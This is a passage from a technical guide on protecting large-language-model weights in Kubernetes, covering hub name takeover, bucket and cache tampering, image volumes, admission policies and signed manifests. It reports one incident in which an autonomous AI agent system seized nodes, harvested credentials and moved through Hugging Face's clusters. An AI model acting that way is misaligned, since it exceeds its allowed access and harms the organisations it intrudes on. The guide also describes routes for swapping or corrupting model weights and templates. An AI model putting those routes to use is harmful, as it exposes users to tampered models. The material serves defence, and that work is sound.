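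Saraf and Balassiano searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each platform, they registered an abandoned publisher name on Hugging Face, uploaded a model containing their own code under that name and deployed it on the platform. Both times they gained access to the container that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be taken over in the same way. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but the researchers still described the risk as unresolved when they published in September.

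In the running example, a server that requests example-org/chat-70b by name could load an attacker's weights if example-org deleted its account and the attacker registered the name. A request that pins a full commit hash would fail, because the attacker's repository would not contain that commit.

An attacker can also publish a malicious model under a new name and wait for downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. The counter showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers that number almost certainly inflated. The malware was in a script that the instructions told users to run, so a model server that loaded only the weights would not have started it.

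Düzgün's scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. The count, about 1.5 per million repositories, includes only GGUF models. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report by 黃, says the downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models three days later. Two of the models carried a Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that model servers never read. Their publisher later changed the chat templates so that each answer began with a command that would unpack the program if the user ran it. A company that served such a model would have sent the command to its own customers.

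As with container images, neither a digest nor the publisher's signature would reveal a model that was malicious from the start.

### Whoever can write to the bucket or volume

Training jobs, engineers and download jobs may all have write access to model storage. Any of them, or an intruder who takes over one of their accounts, can replace the weights that every later pod loads, even with no permissions in the cluster.

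In June 2026, Unit 42 published a demonstration of an attack that required no access to the victim's cloud account. Google's software kit for Vertex AI put uploaded models in a temporary bucket with a predictable name, without checking who owned it. The researchers created a bucket with that name in advance. When the victim uploaded a 601-byte model, their program replaced it with another file 1.4 seconds later, and Google's service read the replacement about one second after that. The victim saw a normal deployment. Google completed the fix on 15 April 2026, and Unit 42 saw no exploitation in the wild (The Hacker News, 2026).

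The victim still had the original file. If the software kit had recorded the file's digest before the upload and Google's service had checked it when reading the file, the replacement would have failed. The attack is another example of the time-of-check gap, and shows that a program can exploit one lasting two and a half seconds.

Anyone who can write to the storage can also damage a service by restoring an old version of the model that the team withdrew because of a fault. The old version's signature is still valid, so a check that accepts any model signed by the team would accept it.

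### Whoever can write to the node's cache

The cluster's download jobs can write to the copy on a node's disk, as can any pod that mounts its directory with write access. Replacing this copy affects fewer users than replacing the one in the bucket, but the fault is harder to find because replicas on other nodes behave normally.

An attacker with full administrative control of the node has less need to replace a weight file, because they can alter the model server, read its memory or tamper with the program that checks the weights. A file check inside a pod is therefore most useful against someone who can write to the cache directory but does not control the node.

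Attackers have already reached model files this way. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed. The attacker broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found that its container could reach the software that controls containers on the host. The attacker then deployed ransomware that encrypts about 180 file types, including safetensors and GGUF models. Sysdig saw only one session of this attack. Software that can encrypt a model can also overwrite it with a different one, which the owner may not notice as quickly as encryption.

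Some attacks change a model's weights without changing the files. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to edit a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. Their company sells software that detects such changes, but file checks do miss them, because the files on disk still match their digests. An attacker would first have to get the module into the server's process, which a strict image policy makes harder. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports a similar risk from compromised hardware components.

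### Whoever can edit the deployment

Someone who can change the pod specification can point the server at other weights without replacing a file or changing the image digest.

Someone who can edit a pod specification can usually already run code of their choice inside a correctly signed image, unless another policy restricts commands. The specification can override the command that the image runs, and the vLLM image contains a Python interpreter. Loading a malicious pickle file would therefore gain them little.

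Verification helps against someone who can edit the specification only if they cannot also change the expected digest or remove the check. If the specification contains the digest, they can replace it along with the path. If the check runs in an init container, they can delete the container unless an admission policy requires it.

### Corruption and the wrong version

Disks, networks and interrupted copies can also change weights. The effect depends on which bits change. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 flips, the weight becomes about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$, and the model will probably produce nonsense. If the lowest bit flips, the weight changes by less than one percent, and nobody is likely to notice.

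The safetensors loader rejects a file whose size doesn't match the tensors listed in its header, so a file cut short by an interrupted download won't load. A flipped bit in a weight doesn't change the file's size, so that file loads normally.

Loading the wrong version is probably the most common fault, although incident reports rarely cover it. Saraf and Balassiano warn that a model's behaviour can change without any attack if the server does not pin a revision. An interrupted update can also leave files from two versions in one directory. If their tensors have matching names and shapes, the server may load the mixture without an error. Checking every file against its expected digest would reveal the mixture, but checking each file's format would not.

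### How likely a deliberate swap is

A sceptic can accept all of these demonstrations and still doubt that anyone will replace a weight file in practice. An intruder who can write to production storage can probably read it too, and may hold credentials for customer data or for GPUs worth renting out. Either would make money faster than a subtle change to a model.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face supports this view. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system gained control of nodes, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the system to OpenAI's models. The system accessed internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with public models.

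The company had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, but for its models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Its assessment was still under way at the time.

Public evidence of weights replaced inside a production service is scarce, and the Prime Intellect case is the clearest example. Some swaps may go unreported because a team that never compares digests would be unlikely to notice a careful one. Swaps may also be rare, since most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face went after users' passwords or computers, which suggests that attackers currently find those more valuable than a service's weights.

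The threat is greater when write access to the weights is easier to get than the access an attacker would gain by changing them. If the same few administrators control the bucket and the cluster, verifying weights adds little protection against a malicious administrator, though it still catches accidents. If dozens of people and jobs can write to the bucket but only a few can deploy, any of them can run code in production by replacing a pickle file there. Safetensors prevents this if the server accepts no other format and runs no code from the model repository, but they can all still change the model's answers.

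The table lists what each actor can achieve in a cluster that already enforces image signatures and digests.

| Actor or cause | Code that runs at load | Changed answers | Pods affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the upstream repository or its name | Yes, through pickle files, or through repository code if the server permits it | Yes | Those that download after the change without a pinned commit |
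| Can write to the bucket or volume | Yes, by the same means | Yes, including by restoring an old signed version | Every pod that loads from that storage afterwards |
| Can write to the node's cache | Yes, by the same means; an administrator of the node can run code anyway | Yes | Those that load the copy on that node |
| Can edit the deployment | Can usually run code already, inside an approved image | Yes, by selecting other weights | Every pod created from the edited specification |
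| Accidental corruption | Very unlikely | Yes, from nonsense to changes too small to notice | Those that load the damaged copy |
| Wrong version | Only if that version contains code | Yes | Those that load that version |

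## The case for packaging weights as images

On most of the routes above, the pod specification gives only a location for the weights, and an image policy cannot verify the bytes from a location alone. If the team instead stores the weights in a container registry, as an image or another kind of OCI artifact (any content stored in a registry in the OCI format), the weights get a digest. The pod specification in the running example could then identify its 140 GB of weights by a 64-character value, as it already does for vLLM. An admission check could verify a signature on that digest, and the node would recompute the layers' digests during the download.

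*KEP-4639* (2024), the enhancement proposal that added image volumes to Kubernetes, includes a user story about an AI developer who wants to mount a language model's weights beside a model server "without including them in the model-server container image". KServe gets a similar result with modelcars, which run a model image as an extra container in the server's pod. The specification from ModelPack, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) project, defines how an OCI artifact labels a model's weights, configuration and documentation, so that different tools can push and pull the same package.

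Supporters of this approach point out that a company running Kubernetes already has a registry with access control, pull credentials on its nodes and often a signing step and an admission policy. Weights in a bucket need a second version of each. The proposal rejected two other designs partly for this reason. Volume populators, which fill a new volume from an outside source, did not offer "OCI distribution, versioning, and signing". A separate storage driver would have had to handle pull credentials and clean-up itself, and it would have ignored the kubelet's limit on simultaneous pulls.

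Packaging weights as images also limits what people with write access to storage can do. Someone who can push to a registry can add images, move tags and perhaps delete a model, but cannot change the bytes that an existing digest identifies. Anyone who can edit the deployment can still put a different digest in the pod specification, so the cluster also needs a signature check at admission.

### Weights in the server's own image

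The simplest version adds one instruction to the model server's build file to copy the weight files into the image before the pipeline signs it. This works on every version of Kubernetes, and ordinary image policies already cover the resulting image.

The drawback is that the model and the server now change together. A team with ten models and three supported versions of vLLM has to build thirty images. A registry or node stores only one copy of a layer that several images share. But a layer's digest covers the files' timestamps and permissions as well as their contents, so a rebuild that doesn't preserve this metadata can produce a new layer from identical weights. Each node then downloads 140 GB to receive a small fix to vLLM.

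### Modelcars

With a modelcar, the weights have their own image and any compatible server can use it. In KServe, a modelcar works like this:

1. The team builds an image that contains the model under /models and a small base system with a shell, and pushes it to the registry.
2. The user sets the storageUri field of the InferenceService to the image's address, with the prefix oci://.
3. KServe edits the resulting pod. It adds a container that runs the model image, an init container from the same image and an empty shared volume. It also makes the pod's containers share one process namespace, so that processes in one container can see those in another.
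4. The init container forces the node to pull the image before the server starts, and confirms that /models is not empty.
5. The model container writes a symbolic link into the shared volume and then sleeps for as long as the pod runs. The link points to its own /models directory through /proc, where Linux exposes the filesystem of each running process.
6. vLLM follows the link and reads the files directly from the other container's filesystem, without copying them.

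With modelcars, the model image appears in the pod's list of containers, so an image policy that checks every container already checks the weights. The policy has to run after KServe has edited the pod, as it does with KServe's storage initializer.

The design also weakens the separation between containers, because they share a process namespace. The model container has a writable layer on top of its image, as containers normally do, so a process in the pod with sufficient file permissions can change the weights that vLLM reads. The change affects only that pod and disappears with it.

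### Image volumes

An image volume needs no extra container. In the running example, the team replaces the persistent volume claim with an image reference:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: registry.example.com/vllm@sha256:9b1e...47c2
    args: ["/models/chat-70b"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models/chat-70b
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    image:
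      reference: registry.example.com/models/chat-70b@sha256:5c0d...e18f
      pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

Building the package takes little work. DZone's *OCI Images as Kubernetes Volumes* uses a two-line build file that starts from an empty image and copies the files in, so the package needs no shell. A registry client such as ORAS can also push archives of the files directly.

KEP-4639 describes what happens on the node:

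1. Before starting the containers, the kubelet calls the container runtime's ordinary pull function with the volume's reference. It uses the same credentials as for container images.
2. The runtime downloads the content and returns an identifier for what it pulled.
3. The kubelet includes that identifier in its request to create each container that mounts the volume.
4. The runtime merges the layers into one directory and mounts the directory in the container. If two layers contain a file with the same name, the file from the higher layer replaces the other.
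5. When the pod ends, the runtime removes the mount. The files stay on the node until the kubelet clears unused images, and the kubelet must keep any image that a pod still uses.

The mount is always read-only, so neither vLLM nor any other container in the pod can change the weights through it. Someone who controls the node can still access the unpacked files.

The pull policy takes the same values as for containers but applies to the whole pod. Under Never, the node accepts only a copy it already has, which suits clusters without network access. Under Always, it contacts the registry once per pod, not each time a container starts. A container that restarts after a crash therefore keeps the same weights, even if someone has moved the tag. A replacement pod resolves the tag again and may get different weights. If the reference contains a digest, the pull policy affects only whether the node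 contacts the registry.

### From alpha to stable

Kubernetes merged the proposal in June 2024 and announced image volumes as an alpha feature in version 1.31 (Kubernetes, 2024). The feature needs support in the API server, the kubelet and the container runtime. Under the proposal, it would stay off by default until both CRI-O and containerd, the other widely used runtime, had at least a release candidate with support. CRI-O had initial support from its own version 1.31, and containerd added support in version 2.1.0.

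Sources differ on when the ImageVolume feature became beta. The Kubernetes release post announces beta in version 1.33, off by default, while the KEP's page gives 1.34. According to the KEP's history, the team aimed for 1.33 in early 2025 and moved the target to 1.34 that June. Kubernetes then turned the feature on by default in 1.35, and its page *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists it as stable from 1.36. Either way, an administrator on 1.33 or 1.34 has to turn on the ImageVolume feature gate.

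Version 1.33 also let pods mount a single subdirectory of the artifact. A team could store several variants of a model in one artifact and choose between them in the pod specification, though the node would still pull the whole artifact.

A node with an older runtime usually fails to create the container, with an error about a missing host path. The KEP's manual testing notes also list a case in which the container starts without the volume. vLLM would then find no model and stop, unless its own image contains files at the same path, which it would load instead.

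### Policies that read only container images

Image volumes allow image policies to check the weights, but many policies may not do so. Before Kubernetes 1.31, a pod specification could refer to images only in its lists of containers, init containers and ephemeral containers (temporary ones for debugging). Image volumes added the list of volumes. KEP-4639 warns that webhooks that check a pod's images need an update to cover this list. Without that update, a webhook would find a valid signature on the vLLM image in the example above and accept the pod, regardless of who built the weights.

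Kubernetes had the same problem in its own code. Its AlwaysPullImages plugin makes nodes contact the registry for every image, and the KEP required changing the plugin to set the pull policy on volumes too. The problem is worse for a webhook built with Kubernetes libraries older than the feature. It typically discards fields it does not recognise when it decodes the pod, so its policies cannot refer to the volume's image at all.

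The omission also lets in unsigned programs. The KEP suggests limiting image volumes to content that cannot run, but according to its history, the team dropped the noexec requirement in June 2025. Noexec is a mount option that stops Linux from running programs directly from a volume. Someone who can create pods could therefore mount a volume from any registry the node can reach in a container that uses an approved image, and set the container's command to a program on that volume. An image policy that checks only the container lists would accept the pod.

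The documentation for the main verifiers consistently refers to containers. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes the policy type that replaces Kyverno's older image rules. Kyverno automatically extracts the images from pods and gives the policy a list called `images.containers`, which the page defines as all container images in the resource. The page does not mention volumes. A policy can supply its own expressions for finding images, but the page describes this for custom resources and JSON payloads, so a team would have to test whether it works on a pod's volumes.

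Teams that write such a rule should use the new policy type, because Kyverno (2026) deprecated the old one in version 1.19, released in August, and planned to remove it in version 1.20, expected in November. The new type does not use a pod's own pull credentials. If the model registry is private, the administrator has to list the credentials in the policy and, if they are stored in a Secret, copy that Secret into Kyverno's namespace.

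Sigstore's documentation doesn't describe any check of volume references in policy-controller either. An administrator can write an extra rule that receives the whole pod specification and could refuse an image volume without a digest. But the rule runs after policy-controller has validated a matching container image, so it would not check the signature on the weights.

SUSE's admission controller uses the policy engine Kubewarden. According to SUSE's *Secure Supply Chain*, its ready-made signature policy checks containers, init containers and ephemeral containers. Kubewarden's *verify-image-signatures* states that the policy accepts a pod if none of its containers match the configured image name. The underlying functions are more general, since SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* explains that Sigstore signatures can cover any OCI artifact and the functions take a registry address as text.

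A custom SUSE policy could therefore verify model volumes. SUSE's *Sigstore host capabilities* gives a sample that collects the container images in a pod with an expression in CEL, a small language for Kubernetes policies, and verifies each image's signature. A similar expression collects the volume images:

```
has(object.spec.volumes)
  ? object.spec.volumes.filter(v, has(v.image)).map(v, v.image.reference)
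  : []
```

Anyone who adapts the sample should try it on an unsigned image first. Before collecting the init containers' images, the sample checks for a field called initContainerImages, but pod specifications have no such field. As published, the sample therefore appears to verify no init containers.

Google's Binary Authorization enforces image rules on Google's managed Kubernetes service. Upbound's reference page for the policy object describes a rule for all container images in a request to create a pod. For pods that are already running, Google Cloud's *Use the simple signing attestation check* refers to container images "associated with Pods". *Continuous validation overview*, also from Google Cloud, says every configured check runs on each image unless the policy exempts it. An image volume could fit these descriptions, but none of them mentions one.

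An administrator can test whether a cluster's image policy covers image volumes by creating two pods, one with a signed server image and an unsigned image volume, and the other with an unsigned server image. If the API server accepts the first pod and rejects the second, the policy is working but does not cover volumes.

### Verification when the node pulls the volume

A node that checks signatures itself is more likely to cover image volumes, because the kubelet uses the same pull function for volumes as for containers. An unsigned model volume should fail CRI-O's policy.json check when it is pulled, but neither the Kubernetes (2023) post on that check nor the KEP confirms this for volumes.

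It is unclear whether CRI-O verifies volume images that are already on the node. Its second check, at container creation, needs the image name that the user wrote. The kubelet's request has a field for that name, but the kubelet sets it only if the name is available at that point, according to the field description reproduced in Kubernetes' *KEP-5365* (2025). The KEP does not specify whether the name is available for a volume. Operators who rely on CRI-O should test both a volume image that is already on the node and one that the node has to download.

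containerd has no built-in equivalent of policy.json. Since version 2.0, an administrator can install verifier programs that containerd runs before a pull, but whether they run for the kubelet's pulls depends on the version and configuration. The same test applies.

| Verifier | Images that its documentation covers | Image volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno | Container images in pods and pod templates | Not mentioned; custom extraction documented only for other objects |
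| Sigstore policy-controller | Container images in pods and their parent objects | Not mentioned; an extra rule can require a digest |
| SUSE's admission controller | Containers, init containers and ephemeral containers | Not in the ready-made policy; a custom policy could verify signatures |
| Google Binary Authorization | Container images in or associated with pods | Not mentioned |
| CRI-O with policy.json | Images that the node pulls | Probably covered at the pull; not confirmed |
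| containerd | Depends on the installed verifier programs | Depends on version and configuration |

### A rule that requires digests

An administrator can at least make every image volume name its content by digest, and needs no webhook to do it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a type of policy that the API server evaluates itself. Kyverno (2024) shows one that goes through the volumes of a Deployment and forbids host paths. The same pattern works for image volumes:

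```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: image-volumes-need-digests
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.volumes) ||
      object.spec.volumes.all(v, !has(v.image) ||
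      v.image.reference.matches('@sha256:[a-f0-9]{64}$'))
    message: "Image volumes must give a SHA-256 digest."
```

The expression accepts a pod if it has no image volumes or if the reference for each image volume ends in a full digest. Checking at creation is enough because Kubernetes does not let anyone change a pod's volumes later. The policy blocks violating pods only if the administrator also creates a binding object with the action Deny. The binding in Kyverno's host-path example uses Audit and Warn, which report a violation but still admit the object.

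This rule prevents the tag race for weights, but it accepts any digest, no matter who published the model. An attacker who can create pods can push a model to a registry and reference it by digest. The administrator could add a condition on the registry's name, or have the policy read approved digests from a ConfigMap as a parameter, though anyone who can edit that ConfigMap could then approve a model. The rule also doesn't cover other volume types, so a pod can still load its weights from a persistent volume claim unless another rule forbids that for model servers.

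Digests are worth requiring even where a verifier checks signatures on volumes. Nirmata's *v1.18* (2026), the release notes for a commercial build of Kyverno, describes a critical flaw that the company fixed in October 2026. Kyverno cached verification results under the text of the image reference. If the reference had a tag but no digest and somebody moved the tag, Kyverno could apply the old image's pass to the new image. The fixed version neither stores nor uses cached results for references without a digest.

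Another flaw described in those notes would have affected modelcars. If an administrator exempted one trusted image from signature checks, Kyverno skipped the checks for every image in the same pod. Few publishers sign container images of their models, so a team might well exempt a third-party model image, and before the fix that would have exempted the vLLM image as well.

### Finding out which weights a pod mounted

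Kubernetes reports the digest of each container's image in the pod's status, but it initially did not do so for image volumes. If a pod mounted chat-70b:latest, the API showed the tag and the mount path. Someone investigating a wrong answer from the model could look up the tag in the registry, but it might point to a different image by then. To find out which image the node had used, they would have had to log in to each node and query the container runtime.

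KEP-5365 adds the missing field, `status.containerStatuses[].volumeMounts[].volumeStatus.image.imageRef`, so each container that mounts the volume has its own entry. The runtime resolves the reference to a digest and returns it to the kubelet, which writes it into the status. The feature entered alpha in Kubernetes 1.36. In September 2026 its developers approved it for beta in version 1.38, where it will be on by default. CRI-O and containerd support the field, but the kubelet leaves it empty if the runtime does not.

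The proposal's main uses are monitoring, comparing digests in deployment tools, and moving virtual machines between nodes. A script could also use the field to check the model digests of every pod in the cluster against the approved list, including pods that started before the administrator wrote any rule about volumes.

The status records what the runtime reported after the pull, so it can reveal a wrong model but cannot stop it from loading. The proposal notes that a bug in the runtime could produce a wrong value, and an attacker who controls the node could also falsify it. Where the admission rule already requires a digest, the field mostly confirms that the node followed the specification.

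### Repackaging, registry limits and disk space

Publishers rarely release weights as OCI artifacts, so a pipeline has to download, archive, hash and upload 140 GB to the registry for each new version. Fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight file, so two versions of a model share almost no layers. Ten versions take up 1.4 TB in the registry, while a team that overwrites a shared directory stores only 140 GB but loses its old versions.

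Registries also set limits with ordinary software in mind. GitHub's container registry, for example, limits each layer to 10 GB. A model in a few dozen files of about 5 GB each fits if every file gets its own layer. A single 40 GB file does not fit, and the packaging tool cannot cut it into pieces, because the runtime merges directories but doesn't join parts of a file. The team would have to split the model into smaller safetensors files, which changes the files' digests.

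Packaging weights as images can save disk space when several pods on a node serve the same model. KServe's storage initializer downloads a separate copy for each pod, so two replicas of a 140 GB model use 280 GB, while pods that mount the same image share one copy. But some runtimes keep the downloaded archives as well as the unpacked files, and weights hardly compress, so even one copy can take up nearly 280 GB. The kubelet also deletes unused images when the disk fills up, so a node that briefly stops serving a model may have to download it again.

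A large pull can also delay other pods on the node. By default, the kubelet pulls one image at a time, so any other pod that needs a new image has to wait until the weights have arrived. Administrators can allow parallel pulls, and probably should on clusters that serve models from images.

### The publisher's signature and the new digest

Some publishers sign their models in a format such as OpenSSF Model Signing, in which the signature covers a manifest, a list of files with their digests. A team that packages the model creates a different digest, and the publisher's signature says nothing about it. An archive layer contains the weight file along with its name, permissions and timestamp, so

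$$\text{SHA-256}(\text{archive}(\text{file})) \neq \text{SHA-256}(\text{file})$$

When a cluster verifies the image's signature, it confirms that the team's own pipeline packaged these bytes, but not that the pipeline started from the files the publisher signed. A weight file swapped before packaging would therefore pass every later check.

The team can keep part of the link to the publisher by putting the publisher's signature file in the package beside the weights. Any program that mounts the volume can then hash the files and check them against the publisher's list. This restores the original guarantee, but the program has to read all 140 GB, which the image check had made unnecessary.

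Weights take less work to verify when each file is stored as its own layer, without an archive around it. The layer's digest is then the SHA-256 of the file, which Hugging Face also uses to identify large files and which a publisher's manifest may contain. A verifier could fetch the artifact's manifest, a few kilobytes of text, and compare its digests with the publisher's. Under KEP-4639, runtimes are expected to accept plain files as layers, but supported formats can vary by runtime, so a team has to confirm that its nodes can mount such a package.

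With ordinary archive layers, someone has to verify the publisher's files just before packaging them and then sign a statement linking the old digests to the new one. The build pipeline is the natural place to do this because it is the last program to handle the files in the form the publisher signed.

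## The case for verifying files in the build pipeline

Supporters of a single check put it in the build pipeline because the pipeline handles the weights before anyone packages or converts them. The pipeline verifies the weights once, when they enter the organisation, and then keeps them in storage that nothing else can write to. Pods load the weights from that storage without hashing them again.

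The main advantage of verifying files in the build pipeline is that it happens once per model version instead of once per pod. An import job can take hours to hash, scan and test the 140 GB in the running example without making customers wait. If a check fails, the job stops and production continues with the old model. The cluster needs no new features, so this works with a persistent volume, a bucket or KServe's storage initializer.

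Verifying files in the build pipeline also makes admission policies more useful. If only the pipeline can write to the bucket, a policy that restricts model servers to the bucket's address also restricts them to weights that the pipeline accepted.

### From a public hub to internal storage

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The team chooses a model and records the full commit hash of the revision it wants. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of recurring faults in software that uses language models, includes calling a model by a moving alias instead of a fixed version.
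2. A pipeline job downloads that commit into an empty directory on its own disk.
3. The job computes a SHA-256 digest of each file.
4. The job compares the digests with a list from an independent source, such as the publisher's signed manifest.
5. The job scans for pickle files and repository code, rejects formats that the server doesn't need, and runs the team's own tests on the same copy.
6. The job uploads the files to a new path in an internal bucket, or packages them as an image.
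7. The job proposes a change to the Git repository that holds the deployment files. The change adds the manifest and points the pod specification to the new path.

The job should upload the same copy of the files that it checked. If it verifies files in a shared staging bucket and then copies them from there to production, anyone who can write to the bucket can replace a file after the check and before the copy.

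Each version needs its own path, preferably one that contains the digest of its manifest, such as models/chat-70b/sha256-5c0d…/. This prevents pods that start during an update from finding files from two versions in one directory.

Committing the manifest puts a model change through the same review as a code change. Reviewers can't judge 140 GB of numbers, but they can read the configuration file and the chat template, which are usually small. A changed template stands out when they compare two versions. If the service later misbehaves, investigators can also compare its files with the manifest.

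### Three files and three faults

Suppose a small model has two weight shards and a configuration file. (A real one would also have tokenizer files.) The pipeline's manifest, with shortened digests, is:

```
e1b7...20c4  config.json
5a90...bd13  model-00001-of-00002.safetensors
c46f...7e8a  model-00002-of-00002.safetensors
```

The standard Linux command `sha256sum --check` reads this list, hashes each file in it and compares the results.

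If someone changes one byte in the second shard, the shard's digest changes completely, for example to 19d2...f05b. The command reports that file as FAILED and exits with an error, which stops the pipeline. This happens whether the byte is part of a weight or the file's header.

If config.json is missing, the command can't open it and also exits with an error.

If someone adds a file called chat_template.jinja, the command still reports three correct files and exits successfully, because it checks only the listed files. vLLM loads tokenizers with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses a template file with that name instead of any template in the tokenizer configuration. The added file could therefore change every prompt the model receives.

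Let $E$ be the set of (path, digest) pairs in the manifest and $F$ the set of pairs computed from the directory. The command tests only

$$E \subseteq F \qquad \text{whereas the pipeline needs} \qquad E = F$$

| Change | `sha256sum --check` | Test for $E = F$ |
|---|---|---|
| One byte changed in a shard | Fails | Fails |
| config.json missing | Fails | Fails |
| chat_template.jinja added | Passes | Fails |

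A pipeline can run the stricter test by comparing the names of the files in the directory with the manifest. Harmless extra files will also fail this test. For instance, Hugging Face's download tool can leave a metadata folder in the target directory, which the job has to delete before the comparison.

### Where the expected digests come from

Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest for each large file. A pipeline that downloads a file and checks it against that digest will detect an interrupted or corrupted download, but not a malicious upload. If an attacker steals the publisher's account and uploads altered weights, the hub displays the digest of the altered file, and the check passes. Linux distributions such as Ubuntu sign their lists of digests because an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its digest.

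The expected digests have to come from a source the attacker does not control. The best source is usually a manifest that the publisher signed with a key or identity the team already knows. Digests from a second distribution channel are weaker evidence, and they are useless if one stolen account controls both channels.

Without such a source, the team can record the digests when it first downloads the files. Later imports of that version will then fail if the files have changed. But if the first copy was already malicious, the team will have recorded the attacker's digests as correct.

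A commit hash that the team recorded earlier provides some independent evidence. Hugging Face repositories keep large files outside Git. For each one, Git stores a pointer containing its size and SHA-256 digest. The commit hash depends on these pointers, so it fixes the digests of the weights. A Git client checks this chain as it fetches the repository. A program that requests single files over the web relies on the hub to return the right ones, unless it recomputes the digests itself.

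Signatures can have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to verify a model from NGC, the company's model catalogue, using a signature and certificate that are also downloaded from NGC. Someone who controlled NGC could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A pipeline should therefore obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it in its own repository.

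The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) has the consumer decide whether to trust an identity before checking its signature. The order matters because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 25 June 2025) announced a common format for signed models. The AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format, with Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA among the contributors. The signature sits in a separate file, normally model.sig, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model.

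One signature covers the whole list of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that when each file is signed separately, users can combine correctly signed files from different versions. A server could then load an old tokenizer with new weights. A signed list prevents such mixtures because it specifies which files belong together.

The signature file has four layers, from the inside out:

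1. **The list of files.** Each entry contains a path relative to the model directory and a digest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents the defaults: the tool hashes each file whole with SHA-256. It can also use the BLAKE2 or BLAKE3 hash functions, or hash large files in pieces of 1 GB so that several processors can share the work. A manifest of pieces contains no whole-file digests, so nobody can compare it directly with those on Hugging Face.
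2. **An in-toto statement.** In-toto is a general format for signed claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains its own type, the subjects with their digests, the type of claim, and the claim itself, which the specification calls the predicate. Sigstore's documents differ on where the list of files goes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) puts it in the subjects, while Sigstore's *model_signing* describes a predicate that identifies all the model's components.
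3. **A signing envelope.** The format, called DSSE, holds the statement and the signature over it. The signature also covers a label for the kind of content, so nobody can pass off a signed model statement as some other signed document.
4. **A Sigstore bundle.** This outer layer adds the material a verifier needs, which depends on how the publisher signed.

The publisher can sign with a key, a certificate or a short-lived identity, and in each case the verifier must already have something to compare the signature with:

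| Signing method | What the signer uses | What the verifier must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A long-lived private key, in a file or a hardware device | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key and a certificate for it | The root certificate of the authority it trusts |
| Short-lived identity | A login, or the identity of an automated job | The expected identity and the login service that confirms it |

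The last method, which the tool uses by default, is the "keyless" signing that Cosign also offers for images. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it for every training pipeline. The training job receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and stores it with the signature in the Rekor log. Anyone can later confirm from the log that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature stays useful after the certificate expires.

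A GitHub job's identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch, so anyone who can change that workflow on that branch can sign models as the organisation. An automated job also has to set the signing tool to use the job's identity, because the default setting described in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* requires a person to log in.

The log is append-only, so a rogue employee who signs a model with the company's identity leaves a public record. The record helps only if someone looks at it, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The tool records only keyless signings, so the log doesn't cover models signed with a key or an ordinary certificate. A company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log can point the tool to a private Sigstore installation.

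### What the tool checks, and in what order

The tool first checks the signature on the statement against the key, certificate or identity that the user gave. Until that check succeeds, anyone could have written the list of files. The tool then hashes the files in the directory and compares the result with the signed list. Checking the signature first also saves time, because a forged signature fails within moments, before the tool has read 140 GB.

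In Red Hat's demonstration, the author signs a small model from IBM's Granite family and verifies it successfully, then deletes config.json and runs the verification again. The tool reports "Signature mismatch", although the signature is still valid and the missing file caused the error. Version 1.1.0 added details about the cause to such messages.

The verifier can be faulty too. Sigstore's *Releases* describes a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool that made it report success and exit with a success code after a failed verification. A pipeline that relied on that code would have promoted altered weights. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. As a simple precaution, the pipeline can change one byte in a copy of a small signed model and confirm that the tool rejects it, at least whenever the team updates the tool.

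The tool raises an error if it finds a symbolic link, unless the user allows links. Hugging Face's cache uses symbolic links, so running the tool on the cache causes this error. If the user allows links, the verified directory depends on files stored elsewhere. Downloading to an ordinary directory avoids the problem.

### Files that a signature leaves out

By default, the tool leaves only Git's own files off the list, such as the .git directory, which a model server doesn't read. The signer can exclude other paths, and excluding a directory excludes everything in it. The documentation's example excludes README.md, which is also harmless to leave out.

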